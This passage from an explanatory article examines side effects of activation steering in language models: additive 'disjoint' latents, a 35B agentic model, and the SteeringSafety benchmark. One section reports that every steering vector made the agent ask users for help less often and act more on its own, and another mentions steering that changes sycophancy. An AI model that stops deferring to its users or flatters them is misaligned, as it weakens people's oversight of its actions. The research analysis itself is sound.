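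When the correlation was stronger, steering was clearly less selective in only one of the six comparisons, Top-K in Pythia, and more selective in several others. Correlated training data therefore cannot be the main cause of the side effects. Arad and colleagues had found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output, which could explain the side effects. But when Mueller and colleagues instead chose latents by their estimated influence on the final-layer probe, the steering effects became larger and slightly less selective.

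The sentences are simple, the models are small, and a probe on the final layer is only a proxy for what a model writes. But the few printed examples of generated text suggest that complete correlation affects steering. When Pythia was steered towards positive sentiment with an autoencoder trained at a correlation of 1, it produced a sentence about "high-fidelity material" in an air-conditioning system, which sounds more technical than positive.

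### Effects that add up but still spread

The side effects don't seem to come from interactions between latents, where steering one changes what another does. Mueller and colleagues steered two latents separately, added up their effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum predicted the combined effect with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction. They call latents whose effects add up in this way *disjoint*.

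Disjoint latents can still be unselective, as a small example with invented numbers shows:

| Steered latent | Change in economic score | Change in social score |
|---|---|---|
| A, the economic latent | +2 | +1.5 |
| B, the social latent | +0.5 | +3 |
| A and B together | +2.5 | +4.5 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the first two, so A and B do not interact. But A changes the social score almost as much as the economic one.

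This can happen even if the two latents have perpendicular directions. Suppose A moves the activation by (2, 0) and B by (0, 2), and the later layers compute

economic score = first number + 0.25 × second number

social score = 0.75 × first number + 1.5 × second number

These formulas give the table above. If the later computation is linear, effects add up whatever the numbers in the formulas are. Selectivity depends on those numbers, which cannot be determined from the directions at the steered layer.

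This may also be why the personality vectors of Bhandari and colleagues still had side effects after orthogonalisation, which changed the vectors but not how the later layers processed them.

### Five vectors and one pattern of behaviour

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (March 2026) found a similar result for the actions of a larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. The model worked as an agent that could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help. For each of five traits, the study trained a probe on an autoencoder's latents, then passed the probe's weights through the decoder to get an ordinary steering vector. Each condition covered 50 tasks.

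The next table gives the effect of each vector at the same strength, measured by Cohen's d. This is the change in the average divided by the standard deviation, and values around 0.8 or more usually count as large.

| Vector | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
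| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector made the model ask the user for help less often, even the deference vector, which should have made it ask more often. No vector had its largest effect on the trait it was meant to steer. The study concludes that all five mainly shift a single disposition to act independently instead of deferring to the user.

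The measures exaggerate this pattern. The study counted a task as deferential if the model asked the user anything and as autonomous otherwise, so the two scores are exact opposites, and a model that did nothing at all counted as autonomous. This matters for the persistence and risk-taking vectors, which mostly stopped the model from asking without making it do much else. The shared pattern is more convincing for the other three vectors, because they also made the model take more actions on its own. Those actions still differed between vectors. At their most effective settings, the autonomy vector led to a mix of running code and searching the web, while 88% of the tool calls under the tool-use vector were web searches.

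The five vectors were nearly perpendicular, but most came from different layers, where a low cosine is little evidence of separation. The tool-use and risk-taking vectors did come from the same layer and autoencoder. Their cosine was −0.065, and their probes predicted the two traits equally well. The tool-use vector increased the model's use of tools, but the risk-taking vector only suppressed the model's behaviour. It therefore did not control risk-taking, even though its probe predicted the trait accurately. The study did not compare its vectors with ordinary differences of means, so it is unclear whether the autoencoder helped.

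### From hallucination to politics

Steering can also change concepts that seem unrelated to the target. SteeringSafety, a benchmark by Siu and colleagues, tests five steering methods that don't use autoencoders on 18 datasets. The political shifts mentioned in the first section came from steering models not to contradict the text they were given. Gemma-2-2B moved to the left and Llama-3.1-8B to the right, especially without a filter that rejects vectors with large effects on ordinary prompts.

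The two models shifted in opposite political directions, which suggests that the link between fewer hallucinations and political side depends on the particular model and vector. If the two went together in the text that models learn from, we would expect both models to shift the same way. The political test had the model agree with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning statement, so we cannot tell from it whether economic or social attitudes shifted.

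As a side effect, steering changed reasoning by less than 2 percentage points on average, but it changed social behaviours such as sycophancy much more. Two methods with the same target could also have different side effects. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases usually reduced the side effects but did not remove them.

An overall score can hide a large change on one dataset. Siu and colleagues summarise side effects as the square root of the average squared change in score across the other datasets. If the score on one of 16 datasets changed by 28 points and the rest did not change, the summary would be only 7 points.

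### What separation in activations predicts

Separate latents or perpendicular vectors are useful for reading a concept. If a latent responds to economic attitude but not social attitude on balanced statements, a researcher can use it to measure economic attitude, even if steering it also changes social attitude. Separation is a poor guide to steering because later layers can connect concepts that earlier layers represent separately, as may have happened when finetuning on economics shifted GPT-4.1's social views. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore measures the cosine between two behaviour vectors separately from the effect that steering one behaviour has on the other.

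Additive effects are more helpful, because they let a researcher predict the effect of steering two latents together from tests of each one alone. In the example with latents A and B, steering A at full strength and B at −0.5 would change the social score by 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 and the economic score by 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. This would steer economic attitude alone, although neither latent does so by itself. Mueller and colleagues tested only positive strengths, so the effects may not add up when one strength is negative. The correction also covers only the concepts that someone has measured, and a researcher trying to reduce hallucination might not think to measure political attitudes.
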